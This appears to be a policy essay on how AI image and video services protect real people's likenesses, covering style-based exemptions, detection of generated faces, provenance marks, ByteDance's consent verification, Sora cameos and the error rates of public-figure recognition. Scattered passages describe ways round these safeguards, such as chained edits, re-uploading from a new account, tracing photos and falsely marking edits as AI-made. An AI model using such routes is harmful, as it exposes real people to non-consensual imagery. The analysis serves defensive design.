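The most direct remedy for the cartoon trick is to flag the beach photo when the service detects a real person in it, and to copy that flag to every picture the service makes from the photo. The same rules then apply to the cartoon as to the photo, however a classifier labels its style. This works for private people too, because the service doesn't need to identify the colleague.

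Some evidence suggests that chains of edits are a weakness. Before Sora's launch, the outside testers OpenAI hired would upload their most troubling result as the starting point for the next attempt. This let them reach forbidden content that no single prompt had produced.

A flag of this kind also has drawbacks. If the first check wrongly flags a mannequin, every later version of the picture stays flagged. The flag should also lapse when the person is gone, for instance after a user removes the colleague to keep only the beach, but checking for that takes another detector, which can also make mistakes. The biggest limitation is that a user can lose the flag by downloading the cartoon and uploading it again from a new account. The service could then recognise its own output from a provenance mark. OpenAI adds such marks to pictures from Images 2.5, but its system card doesn't mention using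 them to restore a person flag. They also wouldn't help with a cartoon from a competitor's app that doesn't add them.

Checking the output catches some of what the flag misses. Images 2.5 can generate pictures from sketches, so a user could trace the colleague's photo, upload the tracing and ask for a realistic version. The upload contains no photorealistic person, but the result does, and a check on the result can apply the stricter rules before anyone sees it. If the upload and the result are both drawings, neither may be detected as showing a photorealistic person. The output check can still block a sexual or degrading picture for its content, but the drawing provides little evidence that the woman in it exists.

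OpenAI's published results don't show how well its system handles such drawings. The closest category in its safety tests for Images 2.5 is "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", but that category also includes religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and other rare cases. With the larger of the two models, harmful pictures got past the safeguards for 1.64% of the category's test prompts. Because that figure is an average across the whole category, the rate for drawings of real people could be much higher.

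A service could also treat style as one signal among several, instead of using it to decide whether any of the stricter rules apply. Style matters a lot when the danger is that viewers will believe a false scene, because few people would take a watercolour of a minister accepting a bribe for evidence. It matters much less for sexual humiliation, since a nude cartoon of the colleague can hurt her even if her workmates know it isn't a photo.

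OpenAI's policy for Sora already worked roughly like this for children. A cartoon style exempted a picture from the ban on animating children, but not from the ban on sexual content. Under the same approach for adults, someone could turn the beach photo into a comic strip and put the colleague on a surfboard, but a request to undress her would fail in any style. Mistakes in borderline cases would also do less harm, because misjudging a filtered photo would no longer remove every protection at once.

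### Should fine art be exempt?

Some artists think services already restrict drawings too much. *Feature Request* (tong-118), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, proposes a fine art exception to the rules on pictures of public figures. It argues that a traditional artwork has a different context from a photorealistic image and is much less likely to deceive anyone, so OpenAI could give professional artists more freedom without weakening its protection against deception and identity misuse.

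Another forum member, jeffvpace, raised the problem of deepfakes and thought this could be a fine line for OpenAI. Someone who signed as "Mark G." replied that the distinction was interesting and said he had passed the idea on as a feature request, but he didn't promise any change.

tong-118 is probably right about deception. Portraits and caricatures of politicians are much older than photography, and viewers know how to interpret them. A rule that treats a charcoal portrait of a president like a fake news photo blocks a lot of legitimate work and prevents little harm.

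However, the exception would be easy to abuse if it depended only on how the picture looks. Anyone can add "as an oil painting" to a prompt, and the service can't tell whether the user is a professional artist. The user could then ask another tool to turn the painting into a photo. A painted style also doesn't make a sexual picture of a real politician any less sexual.

A narrower exception could survive these objections. It would lift the rules meant to prevent deception, keep the ones on sexual and degrading content, and leave the person flag attached in case someone later asks for a realistic version. It would also apply only to public figures, as tong-118 proposed. The colleague has no public role for a portrait to comment on, and an exception for art would reduce her protection without benefiting her.

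## Telling real people from invented ones, and verifying consent

The user who uploads the beach photo might say that an image generator invented the woman in it, so editing the picture can't hurt anyone. Many users could truthfully say that the people in their uploads are invented. Advertisers and small film studios invent people partly to avoid needing anyone's consent, and a service that treats every photorealistic person as real makes their work harder.

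To accept the claim, the service would need to know both that a generator made the picture and that the picture doesn't show a real person. If someone asks ChatGPT for a new portrait based on the colleague's photo, the result is a generated picture of a real woman. Such pictures can be very convincing. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* bases its finding on new pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT.

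### Can anyone tell a generated face from a photograph?

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on the same set of portraits. The set had 70 photographs of real people and two AI versions of each, one from ChatGPT and one from Google's Imagen 3. The human results came from the team's earlier study, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), in which 1,667 adults averaged 85% correct. People in their twenties got 88.5% right, and people in their sixties got 65.9%. Nineteen AI models judged 198 of the portraits, and their scores ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%.

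For a real-person check, the kind of mistake matters more than the overall score. If the software classifies a generated portrait as real, an honest user faces stricter rules than necessary, but if it classifies a photograph as generated, a real person may lose her protection. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Kim and colleagues published.

| | Photographs called AI | AI portraits called real |
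|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 66 | 17 of 132 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 of 66 | 0 of 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 of 66 | 5 of 132 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 66 | 108 of 132 |
| Adults, average | 14% | 15% |

Suppose a service receives 900 photographic portraits and 100 generated ones, and exempts every picture that the model calls AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates, it would correctly exempt about 87 generated portraits and wrongly exempt about 14 photographs. With Claude Fable 5's, it would exempt all 100 generated portraits but also about 205 photographs, so about two-thirds of the exempted pictures would be photographs. Fable 5 separated the two kinds of picture at least as well as Sol did, but it answered "AI" much more readily, which a developer might be able to correct.

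The models' answers were also unstable. Each model saw four labeled example portraits before the test, and when the researchers repeated the test with different examples, a model on average changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. Models released since July 2026 may do better, but the portraits date from July 2025, and image generators have also improved since then.

Even a perfect score on this test would be a poor reason to exempt AI-generated pictures from the stricter rules, because every AI portrait in the test was a version of a real person's photograph. A service that exempted such pictures would have exempted all 132 portraits and left 66 real people unprotected, to the extent that the portraits kept their likeness.

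People do worse when the pictures are harder. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged pictures that included AI images selected to be difficult, and they averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. Hiring reviewers with exceptional face recognition skills might help. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), such people were better than others at spotting synthetic faces, although those faces came from an older type of generator.

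Detectors trained specifically to recognise generated pictures often do badly on generators they haven't seen. *VendorBench-100* (2026) calls this the field's central open problem. The detector in *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) reached only 64.9% accuracy on FLUX.2, a generator that wasn't in its training data. A few examples from a new generator can help a lot. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026), a detector caught about 94% of faces from eight recent generators after adapting to five pictures from each. But that figure covers only fakes, so it doesn't show how many real photographs the detector would have called fake.

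### Why an invented face can match a real person

If a service knows that a picture came from a generator, it could check whether the person exists by searching for the face among photos of real people. A match would seem to show that the generator had copied someone.

Generators do sometimes copy real people. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A generator can reproduce a face from its training pictures. Developers also use extra input to keep one character's face the same across many pictures, and if that input derives from a real person's face, the generator can reproduce that person's likeness.

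Matches also occur when neither has happened, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues call "phantom leakage". They took nine collections of synthetic faces and looked for each face's closest match in several collections of real photos. Earlier work such as *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) had used the same basic method to argue that synthetic faces expose the people in the training data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of pairs showing different people would count as matches. Essentially every synthetic face then matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photos, even when the face's generator had never used CASIA-WebFace in any way.

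Most of this is due to the size of the search. If one comparison in 1,000 gives a false match, comparing an invented face with 494,000 photos should give about 494 false matches. The results also depend on the software. One recognition network matched 0.3% of the faces in a synthetic collection to faces in a set of celebrity photos, while another matched 97.4% using the same set.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure called Scaled Overlap to distinguish copying from coincidental resemblance. It is the chance, in percent, that a random synthetic face is more similar to its closest real photo than a random real photo is to the closest photo of a different person. A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another, and higher values suggest copying. Three of the nine collections showed leakage by this measure, though most synthetic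 images seemed to draw on several people instead of one.

This works for a whole collection of faces, but it can't determine whether the person in a single upload is real. A match for the woman on the beach may be a coincidence, like those that cause false matches to celebrities. If she matches nobody, she may be a real person who isn't in the collection.

### What a provenance mark on an upload can prove

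A provenance mark is better evidence than the face, but only of how the picture was made. A valid mark from a known generator is good evidence that the picture came from that generator. The most common signed metadata follows the C2PA industry standard. OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to videos from Sora 2 and also built internal tools to recognise its own output.

An AI mark on an upload isn't evidence that the person shown is invented. Sora 2 users could make videos of themselves, and those videos had the same metadata as videos of imaginary people. If a service exempted every upload with an AI mark from its stricter rules, a user could use an AI image editor to change a small detail in a colleague's photo, such as the colour of a towel, and upload the result as "AI-generated".

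The company that made the picture can know more than the mark shows, because it may have a record of what the user originally uploaded. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, seems to place some trust in its own output for this reason. According to APIYI, which resells access to ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, users can reuse people from videos the model made in the past 30 days. ByteDance has already applied its upload rules to those videos once.

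A picture with no mark may still be AI-generated. Some generators don't add one, a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and a detector for one company's watermark can't read another's. For example, FAXTR's *How to Tell If an Image Was Made With Seedream (ByteDance)* explains that Google's SynthID check can flag pictures from Gemini or ChatGPT but finds nothing in a picture from ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, which people may then take for a photograph. A service can still choose to treat unmarked pictures as possibly real, since mistaking an invented person for a real one is less harmful than the reverse.

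### How ByteDance changed the rules for Seedance 2.0

ByteDance tried several solutions to this problem in 2026. Its Seedance 2.0 model generates short videos with sound, and users can upload pictures, clips and audio for it to imitate. While the model was in testing in February, the technology commentator Pan Tianhong uploaded a photo of his face and got a video with a voice almost identical to his own, according to TechNode, although he hadn't given the model any recording of his voice.

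ByteDance suspended that ability. Its Chinese video app, Jimeng, also stopped accepting "real-human-like photos or videos" as references. The announcement cited user feedback, which may well refer to the voice problem, but Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) noted that the company hadn't explained the sudden change. Because "real-human-like" describes how a picture looks, the ban also covered photorealistic images of invented people.

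Despite the ban, people could already appear in their own videos through a digital avatar, which Jimeng and ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao let users create if they first recorded their own face and voice. A few days later, ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) stated the general rule in a note below the demonstration videos that anyone who wants to use a real person's portrait needs "identity verification or prior legal authorization".

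The international versions were strict at first. When ByteDance's video editor CapCut began its rollout in March, it didn't let users make videos from pictures or clips with real faces, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). CapCut described this as a restriction for the initial rollout. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) connects the restriction to the outcry over a viral Seedance video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

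Business customers got more options. The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries* reports that BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud business, barred realistic faces as source material but gave approved customers a library of more than 10,000 virtual people. Customers could also get explicit permission from real people. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) adds that customers could complete the facial authorization in the service's online console.

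That left people who had invented a realistic character of their own. APIYI explains to its customers why the filter may block such a character: ByteDance's system examines the picture itself and doesn't simply believe a statement that AI made it. A convincing invented face can therefore get the label "possibly containing a real person". The way around this is to register the picture before using it. Resellers' guides describe three routes:

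| Person in the picture | What the customer does | What ByteDance checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anime or other stylised character | Uploads the picture directly | Whether the face looks realistic |
| Invented but realistic person | Registers the picture as a virtual portrait, then refers to it by an ID | The picture, automatically, in ten seconds or more |
| Real person | Has the person verify themselves, then registers the picture | A live face, and whether the picture matches it |

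APIYI describes virtual portrait registration as "fully automatic, no review", but AllToken's *Portrait*, another reseller's guide, mentions a "style review". APIYI also lists the same face rules for Seedance 2.5, the newer model that reached CapCut in summer 2026.

Registration lets an honest customer reuse an invented presenter without triggering the filter each time, and it gives ByteDance a record of which account registered which face. But if a user takes the second route and registers the colleague's photo as a virtual portrait, something still has to detect that she is real. APIYI says that the system can demand real-person authorization at this point, but not how it decides. A fairly realistic AI copy of her staff portrait might be the hardest case, because the image is in fact AI-generated. A cartoon of her may pass through the first route without any verification.

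### How a real person gets verified

ByteDance's launch post gives the rule but not the procedure. *Seedance 2.0 Real Human* describes the procedure step by step. It is the manual for ComfyUI, a popular program that connects image and video models.

1. The customer uploads a portrait and receives a link to ByteDance's verification page.
2. The person in the portrait opens the link on a phone or in a browser and completes a liveness check, a test that a live person and not a picture is in front of the camera. It takes less than a minute.
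3. ByteDance returns two codes. The Group ID stands for the verified person, and the Asset ID stands for the particular picture.
4. The customer enters the Asset ID in a request for a video, and can reuse it in later requests.
5. To add another photo of the same person, the customer uploads it with the Group ID. ByteDance compares the face with the original verification, and if they match, the new photo is ready to use without another liveness check.

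The link from the reseller AllToken expires after about 120 seconds, so the person has to be ready when the customer creates it. APIYI, another reseller, says the person must log in to their own ByteDance cloud account and take the check themselves. It also warns that blurry pictures, side views and pictures with several faces may fail.

The fifth step requires ByteDance to keep either pictures of the face or a face template from the first check. The manual doesn't specify which, though the choice affects which privacy laws apply.

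Suppose the user verifies himself and then uploads the colleague's beach photo with his own Group ID. ByteDance should reject it because the faces don't match. The software makes only one comparison here, so a stranger's photo would be very unlikely to get through, though a sibling's would have a better chance.

### What the check establishes

If everything works, ByteDance can confirm that a live person took the check and that the picture shows the same face, but not what the person agreed to.

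Suppose the colleague agrees to appear in a safety training video and completes the check on her phone. Her employer now has an Asset ID for her picture, and APIYI describes the ID as permanent. The employer could use it for the training video or for one in which she announces layoffs, and her face would match equally well in both. The check also can't show whether she felt free to refuse when her manager sent the link, or whether she has since changed her mind.

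Pan's experience also raises the possibility that someone may agree to the use of their face without expecting the model to infer their voice. Jimeng at least asks users of its avatar feature for both their face and their voice.

BytePlus may keep a better record of what people agree to. According to YingTu's *Seedance 2.0 Human Face* (2026), a third-party guide, the customer first sends an authorization invitation, which the actor must confirm before verification. The guide advises customers to have the actor review the purpose and to use the picture only for that purpose. A record of this would help settle a later dispute, but the process still relies on the customer to keep to the agreement. A service could also store the agreed purpose with the Asset ID and ask the person again when a request falls outside it.

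The check can also block people who do have consent. In a comment on ComfyUI's announcement of the feature, a visual effects producer complained that an actor's written permission for a film should be enough. The producer expected to have to call the actor in for every new angle. The Group ID should make that unnecessary as long as the face still matches, though heavy make-up or a much younger photo might well prevent a match. The producer also asked why an actor would let a company they have no relationship with keep their facial data, a concern that a reusable ID doesn't address.

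ByteDance's launch post seems to support the producer, since it accepts prior legal authorization in place of identity verification. But the resellers' guides list only the liveness check for real people. A company that wanted training videos of its founder had a similar problem with Google's video model, Veo. In the forum post *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, the company said that he had fully consented, but Veo had rejected his photo for violating its usage guidelines.

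### Sora 2's cameo feature

OpenAI's Sora app gave more control to the person shown by letting people choose who could use their likeness, a feature called "cameo" when the app launched in September 2025. To create a cameo, people followed a series of instructions that proved who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a legal challenge from a company called Cameo, iAfrica reports.

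Both systems check for a live person, but they give control to different people. In Sora, the person shown controlled the settings. In the procedure that ComfyUI describes, the customer who wants to make the video gets the codes, and AllToken also gives the customer the commands for deleting a person's pictures. Sora's system suits friends making videos of each other, while ByteDance's suits a studio with an actor under contract. The colleague would be better off with Sora's, provided she understood the settings.

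Those settings didn't capture everything people wanted to control. Someone could give everybody permission to use their cameo and still object to a particular video. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the discovery that people "don’t want their cameo to say offensive things".

OpenAI put videos of real people through extra filters for non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud, even if the person had opted in. In OpenAI's tests with hostile prompts, the output filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones.

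The feature lasted about seven months. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to concentrate on fewer products. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January, according to The Next Web. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether cameos worked. OpenAI set a later end date of 24 September for developers' access. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promised to permanently delete users' Sora data after any final chance to export it. This gave people who had scanned their faces for a cameo an end date for that data, which a service that keeps running wouldn't necessarily offer.

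### Bystanders, children and the dead

Both systems work best for one cooperative adult. A beach photo often includes strangers, and a team photo may include ten people who would each have to complete the check. ByteDance's procedure mostly avoids this problem because pictures with several faces may fail anyway. A more workable rule might require consent only from people whose likeness the edit changes or places in a new scene. Under that rule, a user could brighten the sky without the consent of the family in the background, but would need it to animate the whole beach. Cropping the picture to one person would solve many of the remaining cases.

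Children can pass a liveness check as easily as adults, but they may not understand what they are agreeing to. A parent can't take the check for them, because the parent's face won't match. Neither ComfyUI's manual nor AllToken's guide describes a way to record a parent's consent. To address this, OpenAI added limits after the check. If its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload or a cameo, OpenAI applied tighter safety thresholds to every video based on it. Teenagers' accounts also had stricter default settings for the use of their likeness.

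Dead people can't take a liveness check. A second commenter on ComfyUI's announcement wanted to animate a photo of their grandmother and wasn't sure whether they would scan their own face and ByteDance would then link that identity to her picture. If the face comparison works as APIYI describes, the commenter would pass the scan, but the photo would be rejected because the faces don't match. The check would therefore block her family as well as strangers from animating her.

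Opt-in systems also can't protect dead people unless the service detects them. People used Sora to make racist videos of Martin Luther King, Creative Bloq reports, though he never created a cameo. A service could accept a close relative's declaration for the grandmother and allow only mild edits, and it could ask King's estate for consent. Either way, it would need documents and someone to review them, because a camera check can't verify a dead person's consent.

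Licensed likenesses also need documents because a licence may cover only one film, one country or one year, even if the actor is alive and willing to take the check. A permanent Asset ID has no such limits unless the service adds them. Customers who just need a presenter can avoid the problem by choosing from BytePlus's library of virtual people. A producer who needs a film's own lead actor can't do this, so the producer's contract remains the best record of what the actor agreed to.

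## Recognising public figures

A film's lead actor may be famous enough for a service to recognise her without a liveness check. It can use her name in the prompt, a stored photo of her, or what a model learned about famous people in training. None of these methods is likely to identify the colleague in the beach photo.

### Names in the prompt

The simplest method is to check the prompt against a list of names. Some companies also have rules against using such names. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars the names of real, known people from generative AI prompts and from the titles and keywords of the resulting pictures.

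A name list is easy to run and explain, but it fails when the user describes a famous person without naming them. It can also flag private people who share a famous person's name. It has a bigger weakness with uploads, because a user can supply a photo of a president and type "put this man in handcuffs", which contains no name.

In 2023, OpenAI tried to keep all public figures out of its image generator DALL·E 3, but descriptions could still produce them. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version sometimes drew a recognisable celebrity when the prompt only mentioned "a famous pop-star". OpenAI extended its blocklist, trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests and added a classifier to remove public figures from finished images. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, changing "Lebron James as a jockey" to "A professional basketball player as a jockey".

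OpenAI tested the result on two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, which GPT-4 had written to ask for public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5% to zero. The second set came from real users, whose prompts had tended to produce public figures without asking for them so directly:

| Result for the users' prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image system refused | 29.0% |
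| Image without a public figure | 36.5% |
| Image with a public figure | 0.7% |

The system therefore refused almost two-thirds of these prompts. OpenAI didn't report how many of the refused users had wanted a public figure, so the number of harmless requests refused is unknown. The 0.7% may be slightly low. GPT-4 identified the faces and people reviewed its labels, so a minor politician whom neither recognised would not have been counted as a public figure.

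### Comparing a face with a stored list

Face recognition can work on an upload that comes with no name. The service stores a face template for each person on its list, computes a template from the upload, and measures how similar the new one is to each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top half multiplies the two templates number by number and adds the results. The bottom half divides by the templates' lengths, so only their direction affects the result. For the templates (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

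The service then takes the highest of the N scores and declares a match if that score reaches a threshold T. NIST (2021) distinguishes this from investigation, where T is zero and the software returns the most similar candidates. A detective can look through ten candidates, but an image service must decide within seconds, without a human reviewer, so its threshold matters a great deal.

The length of the list matters just as much. Let f be the false-match rate, the chance that a single comparison wrongly matches two different people. A stranger's face avoids a false match with one listed person with probability 1 − f, and with all N people with probability (1 − f)^N, if the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

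1 − (1 − f)^N

If a system stores 10,000 faces and has a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a photo of someone who isn't stored has about a 9.5% chance of matching at least one face by mistake. Biometric Update reports that NIST's test of one-to-one comparison now uses a stricter default of 1 in a million. At that rate, the chance falls to about 1%.

| Faces on the list | False alarms at f = 1 in 100,000 | False alarms at f = 1 in 1,000,000 |
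|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Even a 1% error rate can make many matches wrong if few uploads show anyone on the list. Suppose 100,000 people upload portraits, and 1,000 of the portraits show a listed celebrity. If the software misses 1% of the celebrities, it finds 990 of them. If it also wrongly matches about 1% of the other 99,000 faces, or about 985 people, then about half of its matches are wrong.

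Group photos make this worse because the software compares every face with the whole list. For a photo of ten strangers, the 1% rises to about 9.5%. Storing several reference photos of each celebrity also adds comparisons, although it should help the software recognise a celebrity who has grown a beard.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because a woman who looks like a film star will probably match that star in most of her photos, while most people never match anybody. A false alarm rate of 1% could therefore mean that one user in a hundred can hardly use the service. The list also affects some groups more than others, because people of the same sex, age and ethnic background tend to look more alike than two people picked at random. A list full of young actresses will mostly produce false matches for young women.

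A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true matches. At the 1-in-a-million setting, an algorithm from Iris ID, which placed slightly above the middle of more than 350 entries, missed 1.08% of true pairs among border photos. The best algorithms do much better. NIST also tests searches through a whole list, setting the threshold by the rate of false alarms per search instead of per comparison. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in these tests, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting that allowed one false alarm in 1,000 searches.

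NIST now runs such searches on lists of up to 12 million people, according to the French company Idemia's account of the 2026 results in Security World Market. By the formula above, limiting false alarms to one search in 1,000 on a list that long requires a false-match rate of about 1 in 12 billion. Uploaded pictures are harder to match than the police and visa photos used in these tests. But a list of 10,000 celebrities is much shorter, so a developer with a good algorithm shouldn't have to accept a false-alarm rate anywhere near 9.5%.

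### What multimodal models know about famous people

A service can also give the upload to a multimodal model, which handles both pictures and text, and ask whether the picture shows a public figure. This needs no stored templates, because the model learned to link faces with names from its training data. The model can also use clues such as a uniform, a podium or a famous setting. However, nobody can produce a complete list of the people it recognises.

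*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how heavily models can rely on the setting. The researchers took 132 well-known images and replaced the public figure's face with a synthetic one. In one example, a photograph of John F. Kennedy kept its composition but had a stranger's face. When asked who was in the picture, six of the 36 models tested named the original person at least half of the time, and the worst did so in 72.7% of its answers.

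The mistake is understandable, since everything except the face still belonged to Kennedy. It may even be useful for a real-person check, because covering a president's face with an emoji probably won't stop a model from recognising him by the balcony and the crowd. But relying on the surroundings could also produce false positives, for instance when a user puts his own face into a famous photograph as a birthday joke.

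The models did badly on the reverse case, in which the researchers inserted a famous person into a picture where that person didn't belong. One model, Kimi K3, had already identified these people from portraits, but when the researchers asked it only whether each picture was authentic, it pointed out the inserted person or the contradiction in just 5.8% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 27.5%. These figures probably understate what a celebrity filter could do, because a filter would prompt the model directly about the people in the picture. They still suggest that a test of such a filter should include famous faces in unfamiliar places and in the background.

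OpenAI's current safety monitor is a multimodal model, so it may well use knowledge of this kind. The OpenAI system card for Images 2.5 doesn't explain how the monitor recognises people. Google's documentation lists celebrity filters but doesn't describe how they work.

### From blocking everyone to several different rules

OpenAI has changed its rule repeatedly since 2023, and its video rules have differed from its image rules.

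| Product | Adult public figures | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Blocked | None described |
| ChatGPT's image tool (2025) | Allowed, under the rules for uploaded photos of people | Public figures can opt out |
| Sora 2 (2025–2026) | Blocked | Public figures can opt in through a cameo |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) | No general ban | Bans on certain uses |
| Google Cloud's image models | Photorealistic depictions filtered | None listed |

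Ahead of the 2024 elections, OpenAI still said that DALL·E declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. It reversed this policy in March 2025 with the image tool built into ChatGPT. Willison quotes the new policy in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. OpenAI would allow pictures of adult public figures because they could serve "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". It would apply the same safeguards as for uploaded photos of people, so an erotic picture of a senator, for example, was also forbidden. OpenAI also tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18.

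OpenAI's rules were oddly different for text prompts and uploads. Its policy page from July 2025 offered public figures an opt-out form and forbade users to edit pictures of any real individual without explicit consent. As written, the policy allowed a user to ask for a new picture of the president, but not to upload an existing one and change the tie without consent.

OpenAI went back to blocking public figures with Sora 2, which at launch didn't allow users to generate videos of them from text. OpenAI later said it set tighter rules for video than for images because of Sora's greater realism, motion and sound. The block didn't hold, and OpenAI tightened its guardrails after pressure from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Tom's Guide describes the change as a switch from opt-out to opt-in. But according to the launch-day system card, people already had to opt in,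 so at least part of the problem was probably enforcement.

The rule also didn't cover people who had died. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King, OpenAI agreed to let estates request that Sora not depict the people they represent, but maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Now that Sora is gone, this arrangement no longer applies to any product.

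OpenAI's current rules for images hardly mention public figures as a group. The system card for Images 2.5 treats political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations. OpenAI's usage policies ban using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, with no exception for famous people. A photorealistic fake of a president signing a surrender would break that rule, while an obvious caricature probably wouldn't. Neither document mentions the opt-out form, so its current status is unclear.

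OpenAI publishes no error rate for recognising public figures. The nearest result is for political content in general, where harmful images got past the safeguards for 0.35% of test prompts with the larger Images 2.5 model, 0.71% with the smaller one and 1.06% with Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between these rates, which match one, two and three harmful images out of 282 prompts.

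Google Cloud has a simpler and stricter rule, which filters photorealistic depictions of celebrities. It uses separate codes for prompts and finished images. Another code covers "celebrity or child", so a developer who receives it can't tell which of the two triggered the filter. The filter's description mentions only photorealistic depictions, so it seems not to cover cartoons of celebrities.

### Complaints about Google's filter

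In 2026, users of Flow, Google's AI video tool, complained that the filter was blocking people who weren't famous. The first post in the forum thread *Critical Bug* came from a paying subscriber whose invented characters kept triggering a warning about "generating prominent people". The subscriber had renamed the characters, rewritten their descriptions and cut the prompts to the essentials, but almost every attempt with a human character still failed.

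Other users reported similar problems. One had made more than 100 videos with a character before the service began rejecting it. Another made three videos in a row with an avatar of themselves and then couldn't make a fourth. A third, whose avatar had also stopped working, wrote "who knew I was a prominent person!" This user added that the same kind of video still worked in the Gemini app.

These are user reports, and nobody outside Google knows how common the problem is. People whose videos work have no reason to post in such a thread. The first subscriber guessed that an overly sensitive face-matching threshold was the cause.

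When the service accepts a character 100 times and then rejects it, the filter is more likely to have changed than the face. The threshold may have dropped, or the list may have grown, which would raise more false alarms, as in the table above. Small differences between shots could also sometimes push a borderline face over the threshold.

Another complaint concerns a match that was probably correct. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost describes building a service for short videos of a celebrity artist, alone or with a fan. Xerost reported having a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency that covered AI-generated video. Google's system rejected the reference photo before generation started, with a message about "certain prominent individuals".

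The system had apparently recognised the right person but had no way to record the artist's permission, like the authorisation that ByteDance offers its business customers, so better face recognition wouldn't help here. Xerost asked whether the filter applied regardless of any rights the customer held, and whether an enterprise contract or a review would change that. Xerost got no answer to either question in the thread, only a referral to a sales representative or another forum.

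### Who counts as a public figure?

A president is clearly a public figure and a colleague isn't, but a town councillor, a teacher whose video went viral last week, or the victim of a widely reported crime is much harder to classify. A company that blocks public figures has to decide such cases, even if it does so only by leaving a name off a list.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wanted to avoid this. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) argued that the same rules should apply to everyone, whatever their status, and that OpenAI's staff shouldn't decide who is "important enough". The company would instead let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" join an opt-out list.

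Her approach has a technical advantage that she didn't mention. A service that honours opt-outs needs a list of only the people who asked, rather than of all public figures, perhaps tens of thousands of faces. If each comparison has a 1 in a million chance of a false match, a list of 1,000 people gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate for a list of 10,000.

It still requires a judgement about importance, however. OpenAI's form was for "public figures", so someone at the company presumably had to decide who qualified. One reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, and another found the rights of non-public figures an interesting question. It is also a difficult question, because a model that accepts uploads can depict anyone who has ever been photographed. By Jang's own wording, then, the colleague should be able to join the list too.

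If many private people joined the list, false matches would become common, as the table shows. With a million faces and a false-match rate of 1 in a million, 63% of strangers would match somebody on the list. The service would need a far stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the people who had opted out. It would also hold face data on a million people who had asked it to limit its use of their faces, which raises legal questions.

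### Satire, news and elections

Whether public figures should get more or less protection than private people depends on the harm. There is a reasonable case for more, because image models have trained on thousands of photos of them, a fake can reach millions of viewers, and actors also make their living with their faces. BGR called it problematic that OpenAI was willing to let ChatGPT make deepfakes so easily, and recalled Scarlett Johansson's objection to a deepfake video directed against Kanye West.

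The argument for giving public figures less protection is based on their public role. People have a legitimate interest in mocking a minister's decisions, but not a colleague's holiday. A filter that only recognises faces can't distinguish satire from a smear, so a blanket ban on pictures of public figures blocks both. It also stops a teacher from illustrating a lesson on a historical figure.

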